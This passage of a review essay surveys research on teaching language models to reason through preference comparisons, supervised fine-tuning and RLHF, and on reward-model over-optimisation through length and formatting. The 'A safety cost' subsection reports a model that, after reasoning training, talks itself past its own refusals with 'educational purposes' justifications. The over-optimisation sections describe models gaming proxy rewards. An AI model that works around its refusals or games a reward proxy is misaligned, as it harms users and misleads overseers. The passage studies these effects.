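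The evidence that backtracking helps overall is more mixed. Zhao and colleagues inserted the word "not" after every 100 tokens of a model's reasoning on 25 problems. Accuracy fell from 40% to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but stayed at 56% for a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Deleting characters instead lowered both models' accuracy, to 24% and 48%. Distillation changes more than backtracking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason without writing out their steps, and found 34% higher accuracy in runs that switched answers than in runs that did not. However, *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competition mathematics, and found that early, isolated corrections often accompanied right answers,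 while wrong answers more often had clusters of backtracking near the end. Harder problems may cause both the late backtracking and the errors.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem extends the example to any base model and any training method that uses only comparisons. For each such pair, there is some measure of quality for which

$$\frac{\text{average quality of the best model training could reach}}{\text{average quality of the model it produces}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

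Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of strategies and $c$ is a positive constant. A model with 100 times as many strategies as another has a guaranteed worst-case shortfall ten times as large. The result assumes that there are far more possible questions than strategies or internal categories. It holds even if the quality scores for each question lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the strategies.

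To prove it, Zhao and colleagues divide the questions into groups that the model can't easily separate, and assign each group a different top-ranked strategy. In each internal category, the model trained on all these rankings must neglect at least one group, rarely using its top-ranked strategy. They then choose quality scores so that success on the neglected group's questions depends almost entirely on using that strategy, while all strategies score nearly the same on every other question. Because these scores fit the rankings exactly, the training method could not have identified which group mattered.

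The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a damaging measure of quality exists, but not that people's standards resemble it. There is also no agreed way to count a real model's strategies, so the formula doesn't predict how much any actual model loses.

Assuming perfect judges also makes the problem worse, because inconsistent choices can show how strongly judges prefer one answer to another. Suppose the judges in the example instead choose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, using the quality scores in the table. They prefer A to C only 52.5% of the time on the first two questions, but prefer C to A 62% of the time on the third. Over all three questions, C beats A 52.4% of the time, and it now wins the Borda count too.

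Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind for judges with differing tastes. With Bradley-Terry noise and no limit on how far the model may drift from its reference model, RLHF's worst-case loss depends on how reliably judges pick the answer they like better, but doesn't grow with the number of alternatives. With a limit on drift, the loss can grow exponentially with the judges' reliability. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this exponential growth by looking for a model that does well in comparisons with any permitted rival.

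Zhao and colleagues reply that developers can't count on noise to reveal strength of preference. They prove that the shortfall can grow in direct proportion to the number of strategies under another plausible kind of noise, where the chance of choosing an answer is its quality divided by the combined quality of the pair. Scores of 1 and 0.5 then give the same odds as scores of 0.01 and 0.005, so the comparisons don't show which question has more at stake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that judges might almost unanimously favour both fixing a spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also compare each pair only once, but a reward model can still learn from many similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that Bradley-Terry models can pick up significant information about strength of preference this way.

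### Do judges mark down backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether answers that backtrack lose comparisons. They took 50 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each. They then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer to the same question that didn't, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. The prompt was either a set of instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT's contractors or a short request to choose the better answer.

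The main test compared the longest backtracking answer with the shortest direct one. A second version used the shortest answer of each kind, to reduce the effect of length. Each table cell gives the share of choices for the backtracking answer, followed by the share for the direct answer.

| Backtracking answer | Instructions | LiveBench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | InstructGPT-style | 41% / 52% | 22% / 78% |
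| Longest | Short | 30% / 70% | 6% / 94% |
| Shortest | InstructGPT-style | 44% / 56% | 28% / 72% |
| Shortest | Short | 30% / 70% | 22% / 78% |

Direct answers won in every version. When the judge was a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, they won between 72% and 78% of the time. But the LiveBench results with fuller instructions are weak evidence. Every LiveBench percentage matches a whole number of choices out of 27, which suggests that only 27 questions produced a usable pair. If so, the narrowest result was 14 wins to 11.

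Both answers in each pair were correct, so the test leaves out the cases in which backtracking would be most useful. It covers the first two questions in the example but not the third. Even if those cases were included, a strong enough dislike of backtracking could outweigh its benefits. Suppose at least one answer in each pair is right, backtracking is right whenever the direct strategy is, and judges always prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose also that when both answers are right, judges choose backtracking 22% of the time, as in the main MATH test. To win most comparisons, backtracking would then have to be the only strategy with a right answer on more than 36% of the questions. If that figure were 20%, backtracking would be far more accurate than the direct strategy but would still win only 38% of the time.

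A model also stood in for the human judges. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) gives some reason to think people would react similarly. Participants who inspected models' reasoning found it hard to connect premises to conclusions when the text contained self-corrections or branches. But people might still accept an answer they find hard to follow.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling judges not to penalise backtracking. Developers would have to know in advance which habits are useful, and such instructions won't help a model discover an unfamiliar strategy.

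### Hiding the reasoning from the judge

Many reasoning models separate their chain of thought from the final answer, so a judge who sees only the answer can't penalise backtracking in the reasoning. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), a judging model scored only the responses, and training then raised the probability of both the winning response and the thoughts that preceded it. DeepSeek also used preference rewards in a late stage of training R1.

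*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) tested how much the hidden reasoning contributes by training matched pairs of small models on about 7,500 real chat prompts. Both models in a pair learned from the same preference-based reward model, but only one reasoned before answering. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0. Results elsewhere were less consistent. A model trained from the Llama base version scored 80.9 on creative writing with reasoning and 84.2 without it, and one trained from the Qwen base version fell from 72.8 to 67.3 on a test of general knowledge.

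So preference data can encourage long reasoning when judges don't have to read it. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the quality of the final answers. Even when the chain of thought is hidden, the judges' comparisons still don't measure how much better one answer is than another.

### Asking how much better

A few numerical scores could close most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory showing that a number of scores proportional to $(\log|\mathcal{S}|)^2$ is enough to keep the worst-case shortfall below a fixed constant. For instance, judges could flag especially poor answers or say how strong some of their preferences are. They could also declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, if A and C tie on the first two questions and share the points, C wins the Borda count 4 points to 3.

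Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, to measure the size of each preference directly. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements and adapted DPO to learn from the amounts. Labellers reported that these judgements took 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons. In a simplified test, labellers also said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. The adapted method favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

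The researchers found smaller benefits when they trained a full chat model on the real judgements. The two methods matched people's choices about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each choice by the amount people would pay, the adapted method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, which fits the idea that it gave more weight to larger improvements. None of these results show whether numerical feedback produces better reasoning.

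Developers can also ask judges to grade their preferences, for example as "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a statistical method for learning from such grades, which predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. *GOPO* (2026) instead uses only the order of a reward model's scores in training, because reward models usually learn from rankings and the size of their scores may not mean much. This avoids relying on unreliable numbers, but it can't recover information that judges never gave.

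### When judging is easier than writing

Training on comparisons may help a model produce better answers than its human-written examples, if it can learn to recognise better answers than people can write. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this on summaries of Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones in 26% of GPT-4o's judgements. DPO on recorded comparisons raised that to 50%. The researchers then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used the language model to generate 25 new summaries per post, and ran DPO again on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. This raised the win rate to 59% without new human data.

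The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The paper's explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a model can learn to judge from less data. Training against the reward model then limits the search to ways of writing that do well under this simpler rule.

If the extra round of training helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one, the benefit should disappear when judging is no easier, and it largely did. For two-word summaries, the extra round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. It also didn't help when the score measured word overlap with a reference summary that the model wasn't given.

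This is a good answer to the claim that human data can't take a model past its human examples, at least for summarising as GPT-4o judges it. It doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who ask what a model could learn from unlimited comparisons, not how efficiently it learns from a limited number. The answer applies to hard reasoning only where judges can spot mistakes, because a judge who can't find the gap in a long proof may reward the proof that looks more convincing.

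### Rating individual steps

A judge who compares two full solutions gives a single verdict that covers every step. Zhao and colleagues note that such verdicts can be misleading, because a mostly sound solution can end in a wrong answer and a faulty one can reach the right answer by luck. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 15, a judge who marks each step can still give credit for the first 14.

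Labelling steps right or wrong also supplies some of the information that comparisons leave out. "Right" means the same thing on every question, so the labels act as a crude numerical score. An unnecessary but correct check counts as right, so including it doesn't lower the solution's score. If judges instead choose between two possible next steps, they may favour the one that moves forward over the one that rechecks, which again undervalues careful reasoning.

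The instructions given to judges also affect how they rate reasoning. Judges told to mark down every error will penalise a false start even if the model later corrects it, but they may not penalise it if they are asked whether each step makes a correct final answer more likely.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two weaker models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether the weaker models could finish the problem. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B wrote long, repetitive reasoning with frequent backtracking, yet ranked among the five most helpful of the 12 models tested. GPT-OSS-120B, which was more concise and had the highest accuracy, ranked 11th. Text that looks redundant to a judge can therefore help another model reach the answer, although the test doesn't show that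 the backtracking itself helped.

Step ratings are harder to extend to open-ended work. Zhao and colleagues point out that many of these methods still rely on an automatic check of the final answer, which developers don't have for tasks such as trip planning or creative writing.

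## Experiments on teaching reasoning by example

For teaching reasoning, supervised fine-tuning has an advantage over preference comparisons because its examples can show the reasoning itself, including false starts. The model might learn the method from these examples, or it might only learn to produce similar text. Researchers can test which it learned by changing the task after training, since a model that learned the method should be able to handle the new version.

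### Changing the rules after training

The best-known test of this kind is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared SFT with RLVR on two tasks using Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, a navigation task, the model had to follow written directions along city streets. It chose between compass directions such as "north" in training, and between relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time.

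Both methods started from the same model, which had already undergone some SFT, and used equal computing power. The table gives scores under the changed rules. The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of steps that were correct.

| Task | Before | After further SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
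| Navigation as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

When the rules changed, SFT lowered every score and RLVR raised every one. The same thing happened in tests that changed the color of the suits instead. After training on black suits, the model's success rate with red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RLVR and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

The title is stronger than the card game results support, because the model still failed about 85% of games under the new rules after RLVR. Much of the gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the scoring program. RLVR added 6 percentage points with ten rounds of checking but only half a point with one.

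RLVR also needed SFT to work. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the untuned Llama model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to reward. Some SFT fixed the output format, but after heavy SFT, RLVR could not restore performance under the new rules.

### Right moves in the wrong words

The model scored 1.3% on a task it had mostly mastered, which suggests something stranger than poor reasoning. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) propose that the model learned to ignore the rules in its training prompts because those rules never changed.

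They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that gave only the correct move or formula. Qwen solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands (up, down, left and right), but none when they renamed the commands in the prompt as numbers, letters or random symbols.

The researchers then built a "fake" version of the puzzle, in which they told the models to answer in numbers but counted only the old words as correct. Qwen's success rate returned to 93%, and Llama's was 90%. Both models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered in the old words despite the new instruction. Early in training they had usually followed such instructions, so the fine-tuning caused the failure.

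To fix it, Lin and colleagues used four randomly chosen words for the moves in each Sokoban example and explained the words in the prompt. They similarly varied the values of the face cards, and they also tried examples that included a chain of thought. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on four tests. The larger Sokoban grid and the five-card game were harder than anything in training.

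| Training | Sokoban, random symbols | Face cards worth 11 to 13 | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 6% | 19% | 0% |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 84% | 7% | 9% | 1% |
| SFT, chain of thought | 22% | 86% | 28% | 26% |
| SFT, chain of thought, varied prompts | 100% | 89% | 40% | 29% |
| RLVR after brief SFT | 55% | 80% | 10% | 22% |

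Varied prompts solved the problem with renamed commands. They barely helped on the original card test, in which face cards count as 11 to 13, because that test also requires arithmetic with values the model had not practised. Examples with a chain of thought raised success on that test from 6% to 86%. So fixed prompts explain only part of what Chu and colleagues found, and much of the rest is because their examples lacked reasoning.

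The comparison with RLVR is less decisive than it looks in the table. RLVR brought Llama to only 43% on ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline there, but on five-card games it beat the best version of SFT by 37% to 23%. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores. Most importantly, the chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself been through RLVR on the same task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. SFT therefore passed on a method that reinforcement learning had already refined. The results are good evidence that a model can learn to reason from examples, but they don't show where good examples would come from on a problem that no model or person can solve.

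The choice of training problems may matter too. A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, while SFT trains it on the example answer regardless. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested whether this explains the difference in generalisation in models that process images. They sorted training examples by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the examples it always failed raised its accuracy on familiar kinds of picture by 7 points, but cut its accuracy on artistic renditions of the same objects by 14. Fine-tuning on examples it sometimes got right gave the same gain without the loss. They report that SFT generalised better than RLVR once they removed the hardest examples. Their main tests involved recognising and locating objects, so the results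 bear only indirectly on reasoning.

### A fall and a recovery

The length of training can also make SFT look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several base models on 20,480 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with long chains of thought, and they kept only the solutions with correct final answers. They trained the models for eight passes through the data and tested them along the way on mathematics and on subjects absent from the examples.

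For Qwen3-14B, performance outside mathematics fell sharply at first, then rose above its starting level. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 15.5% a quarter of the way through the first pass, recovered to 42.0% by the end of that pass, and reached 54.5% after eight passes. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 41.8% to 29.3% and then rose to 63.4%. Scores on a test of following precise instructions took longer to recover. They fell from 64.2% to 35.6%, were still only 58.2% after one pass, and ended at 68.4%. These figures are averages over three runs, which agreed closely.

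A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on mathematics damages the model's ability to follow instructions. Ren and colleagues reproduced earlier reports of poor transfer by stopping at that point, and found even larger losses with a lower learning rate.

During the dip, the model's answers became much longer. The average response to a problem from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, grew from 1,100 tokens to 22,700 at the bottom of the dip and later settled at 5,300. Early in training, the model wrote long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, it checked its work more usefully and finished sooner.

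This is better evidence about whether an ability is hidden or lost than the fall and recovery in summarisation that Banerjee and colleagues found, because the later examples in their experiment could have taught the skill again. The later examples here contained only mathematics, so they could hardly have retaught programming. A half-learned style of reasoning probably hid the model's programming ability for a while.

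Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. For the same number of training steps, a model trained with eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 61.7% on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000 examples. But when the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, the LiveCodeBench score peaked at 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%.

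Other experiments have found a different pattern. In their survey of the method, Yu and colleagues cite one in which performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then declined. They suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the conflicting results. Chu and colleagues' card game also uses short answers and one fixed prompt, so a model has much less to learn from extra passes over its examples than from extra passes over long chains of thought.

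### What the examples contain

Ren and colleagues also varied the examples while keeping the rest of the training the same. Three of their datasets covered the same mathematics problems. The first used solutions from NuminaMath-1.5, a public collection. The second used solutions by Qwen3-32B without the chain of thought, and the third included it. A fourth dataset replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, from one run on each dataset.

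| Training examples | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Model-written solutions without long reasoning | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Model-written solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% |

Including the chain of thought raised the AIME24 score from 17.0% to 66.0%, even though the problems and final solutions were the same. The longer examples also gave the model far more text to learn from, so the comparison doesn't prove that backtracking or checking caused the improvement. The Countdown result makes that explanation more plausible, because those examples contained little mathematical knowledge but plenty of searching, checking and starting again, and they nearly tripled the base model's AIME24 score.

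Training also transferred from programming to mathematics. When the researchers trained the same model only on reasoning about programming problems, its AIME24 score rose to 60.3%.

With the same number of attempts, Qwen3-14B beat its base model on kinds of problem that were absent from the examples, which it could not have done by merely memorising the examples. This counts against the claim that examples can't teach a model to solve new kinds of problem. But a model wrote these examples, so the result doesn't yet count against the claim that human-written examples can't do so.

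It is less clear whether the model learned to reason or to use reasoning it already had. Twenty thousand arithmetic puzzles cannot teach the geometry needed for a competition, so that knowledge must have come from pretraining. The result fits the view of Zhao and colleagues that examples trigger an existing strategy. An experiment cited by Yu and colleagues, in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, also fits this view. But they also cite evidence against it, in which models trained on chains of thought combined simple skills to solve more complex problems they had not seen. Comparisons that allow many attempts per problem can help settle this question.

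### Style without ability

The same examples helped weaker models much less. After eight passes through the long-reasoning data, the AIME24 score rose by 51 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 36 for the 8-billion one and 20 for the 4-billion one. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score fell from 5.7% to 5.0%, and its MATH500 score from 58.9% to 56.2%.

The smallest model did learn to write long answers and imitate careful checking, but it did not learn how to check its work. Its average AIME24 answer grew from 7,100 tokens to 29,900, close to the limit of 32,768. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it would check 17, 53 and 71 until it reached the token limit.

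InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but weaker at mathematics, and it gained almost nothing from training on Countdown. Its MATH500 score rose from 53.7% to 54.5%, whereas training on long reasoning about mathematics raised it to 80.3%. It apparently needed examples with mathematical content, while Qwen3-14B could apply habits from a toy game to mathematics it already knew.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues described an earlier case of models imitating style without gaining ability in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the tuned models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But targeted tests showed that the tuned models had closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT on tasks that the examples did not cover well. The study is a good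 warning against judging ability by how an answer reads. It is weaker evidence about current reasoning SFT, because its examples predate long reasoning traces and its base models were much less capable than Qwen3-14B.

### Which competition problems become solvable

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined which AIME24 problems SFT enabled a model to solve. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already received general post-training, and divided the problems into four tiers of difficulty.

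The starting model solved more than half of the easy problems but averaged about 10% on the medium ones, half of which it never solved. After SFT on about 1,000 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the medium problems rose to about 90%. The subject of the traces hardly mattered, as training on algebra worked about as well as training on geometry. Accuracy depended on having at least 500 traces, avoiding the shortest ones, and using R1's style of extended reasoning with self-checking. Traces from a Gemini model on the same questions gave lower accuracy.

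On the hard problems, models trained on about 1,000 traces averaged about 25% accuracy. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of traces and levelled off at about 65%, even for a model trained on roughly a million. Models that used reinforcement learning or external tools did better.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to errors that accumulate over many steps. They split one geometry problem into four parts. A model with small-scale SFT solved the parts 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. If the parts are independent, the chance of getting all four right is

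$$1 \times 0.875 \times 0.875 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

In practice, the model solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size with much more extensive post-training, solved it in six. Given several attempts at each problem, the models with small-scale SFT could solve as many AIME24 problems as DeepSeek-R1, so they had the ability but could not use it reliably.

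None of the models did well on the extremely hard problems, which required unconventional approaches or strong geometric intuition. Sun and colleagues ask whether SFT alone can develop such skills, partly because their tuned models tended to follow the same strategies as R1. This narrowing is related to the loss of variety after SFT. But models trained with reinforcement learning also struggled on these problems, so the result doesn't show that the weakness is specific to SFT. The result also reflects the models available in 2025.

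The results by tier call for some caution. The researchers assigned problems to tiers partly according to how well models with small-scale SFT had done on them, so the high scores on the medium tier partly reflect how it was defined. Each tier is also small, since there are only 30 problems in total. The finding that any branch of mathematics will do is more reliable, because it comes from models newly trained for the comparison.

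### A safety cost

Training Qwen3-14B on long reasoning examples made it more likely to help with harmful requests, even though the examples contained only mathematics. Ren and colleagues gave the model 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The base model fully complied with 20.0% of them, compared with 23.3% after training on solutions without long reasoning and 53.7% after training on solutions with long reasoning.

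The base model often refused briefly. The model trained on long reasoning tended to begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then supply the harmful details. A simple phrase detector found such justifications in 67.3% of the trained model's responses, compared with 6.3% of the base model's. Ren and colleagues suspect that the training strengthens the model's general habit of working around obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, the harmful answers are a side effect of the persistence that helps the model with mathematics.

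Training on long reasoning also had smaller trade-offs. The version trained without it followed precise instructions slightly better, and a reward model rated its answers to everyday requests more highly.

### Human-written and model-written solutions

The NuminaMath results are the closest these experiments come to testing human-written reasoning examples, and all three scores in the table fell. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy dropped to 6.5% early in training and recovered only to 20.4%. The model's average answer to an AIME24 problem shrank from about 3,900 tokens to about 950, as one would expect if it was imitating NuminaMath's short solutions.

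Ren and colleagues call the solutions "human-crafted" but don't report who wrote them or whether a model translated or tidied any of them, so it is uncertain how much of the text people wrote. They also describe the solutions as typically short and of mixed quality, sometimes with missing steps. It is reasonable to treat the set as largely human-written, but not as a sample of the best solutions people can write.

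Even if people wrote every word of the NuminaMath solutions, comparing them with Qwen3-32B's short solutions would not isolate the effect of human authorship. The researchers kept only the model-written solutions that reached the correct answer, and they mention no such filter for NuminaMath. The model's solutions were also more complete, and probably closer to what another Qwen model would write anyway. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

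That gap was also fairly small on the hardest mathematics. On AIME24, replacing NuminaMath solutions with the model's short ones added 3 points, and including the chain of thought added another 49. On LiveCodeBench, the same changes added 20 and 15 points, so the poor solutions did a lot of damage outside mathematics.

The evidence therefore suggests that terse worked solutions teach reasoning poorly, even when a strong model writes them. Yu and colleagues also cite a finding that models trained on the shortest correct paths to an answer failed to learn backtracking, while models trained with RLVR did learn it. The evidence also suggests that SFT can teach a capable model to reason, or at least to reason far more reliably, when the examples show the reasoning. Both conclusions hold whether a person or a model wrote the examples.

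A comparison meant to show that human authorship matters would have to separate the effect of authorship from the effect of length. Ren and colleagues tested short solutions from both people and models, but long reasoning only from a model. They had no examples of people writing out all their thinking, including the ideas that failed. Textbooks and competition answers seldom include such reasoning, because people usually tidy a solution before publishing it. Human data could therefore be a poor source of reasoning in practice, even if people are able to provide it.

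Wording is another possible cause. According to Yu and colleagues, Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn better from chains of thought paraphrased by a model than from manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Their explanation is that a model learns more easily from text closer to its own way of writing.

A fair experiment would have people and a model solve the same problems at similar length, keep only the correct solutions, and include a version of the human solutions that a model had reworded without adding steps. If training on the original human solutions worked as well as training on the model's, then brevity was the main fault of collections such as NuminaMath. If only the reworded version worked as well, the wording was at fault. If neither version did, that would suggest the model's reasoning contains something useful that people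 leave out even when they try to write everything down.

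## Experiments on optimising for human approval

Researchers who fine-tune a model on example mathematics solutions can discard those that reach the wrong answer. RLHF usually has no such check. It trains the model to score well on a reward model, which estimates what human judges will approve of, and both the reward model and the judges can be wrong. The trained model may then give worse answers that a more careful judge would mark down, or wrong answers that are harder to recognise as wrong. It may also give answers that are just as good but more conventional, which people can detect only by comparing many of them.

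### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation means training a model so hard on a stand-in for quality that the stand-in's score rises while real quality falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated the scores of this "gold" model as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

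They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

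Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it fades. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective.

Suppose that for best-of-n, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which means choosing from about 147 answers, and the gold score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a gold score of only 0.66, although the small reward model rates the chosen answer higher than the best of 147. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it at 60,000.

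One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The reward model's score for its top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it scored a pothole highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.55, so the decline is clear only in averages over many questions.

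Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep giving them higher scores past the point where length helps. Developers include a KL penalty partly to prevent this, but here it had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

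DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the researchers let the models drift further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With a loose limit on drift, the largest model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the related methods, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

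More preference data delay the decline, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit for a simplified setting in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{gain in true quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 cannot raise the limit.

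They tested the effect of $M$, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest reward model almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, without training a language model or using human ratings.

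All three studies use a model's judgments as the ground truth, so they show the effects of a reward model predicting those judgments badly but can't show the effects of the judgments being wrong.

### Length and formatting

Writing longer answers is the best-documented shortcut to higher reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings: web questions with human ratings, technical questions with forum votes, and dialogue with synthetic preferences. They grouped answers of similar length and measured how much of the reward gain remained within each group. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated judges then compared each trained model with the supervised model it started from.

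| Setting | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

In every setting, a reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On web questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though the chosen answers were longer than those from the model trained on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so pushed the model toward more descriptive text.

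Longer answers can also be better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. So although the results for web questions indicate that the reward model had learned little beyond length, they don't prove that the longer answers were worse.

Formatting can also win approval without improving the content. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding biased examples amounting to less than 1% of the training data gave the reward model a significant bias. Best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of DPO could easily exploit such biases, since adding a list is usually easier than improving the content. Needless bullet points don't necessarily make an answer less correct, so this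 is better evidence that training changes a model's writing conventions than that it reduces the model's ability.

### Agreement with the user

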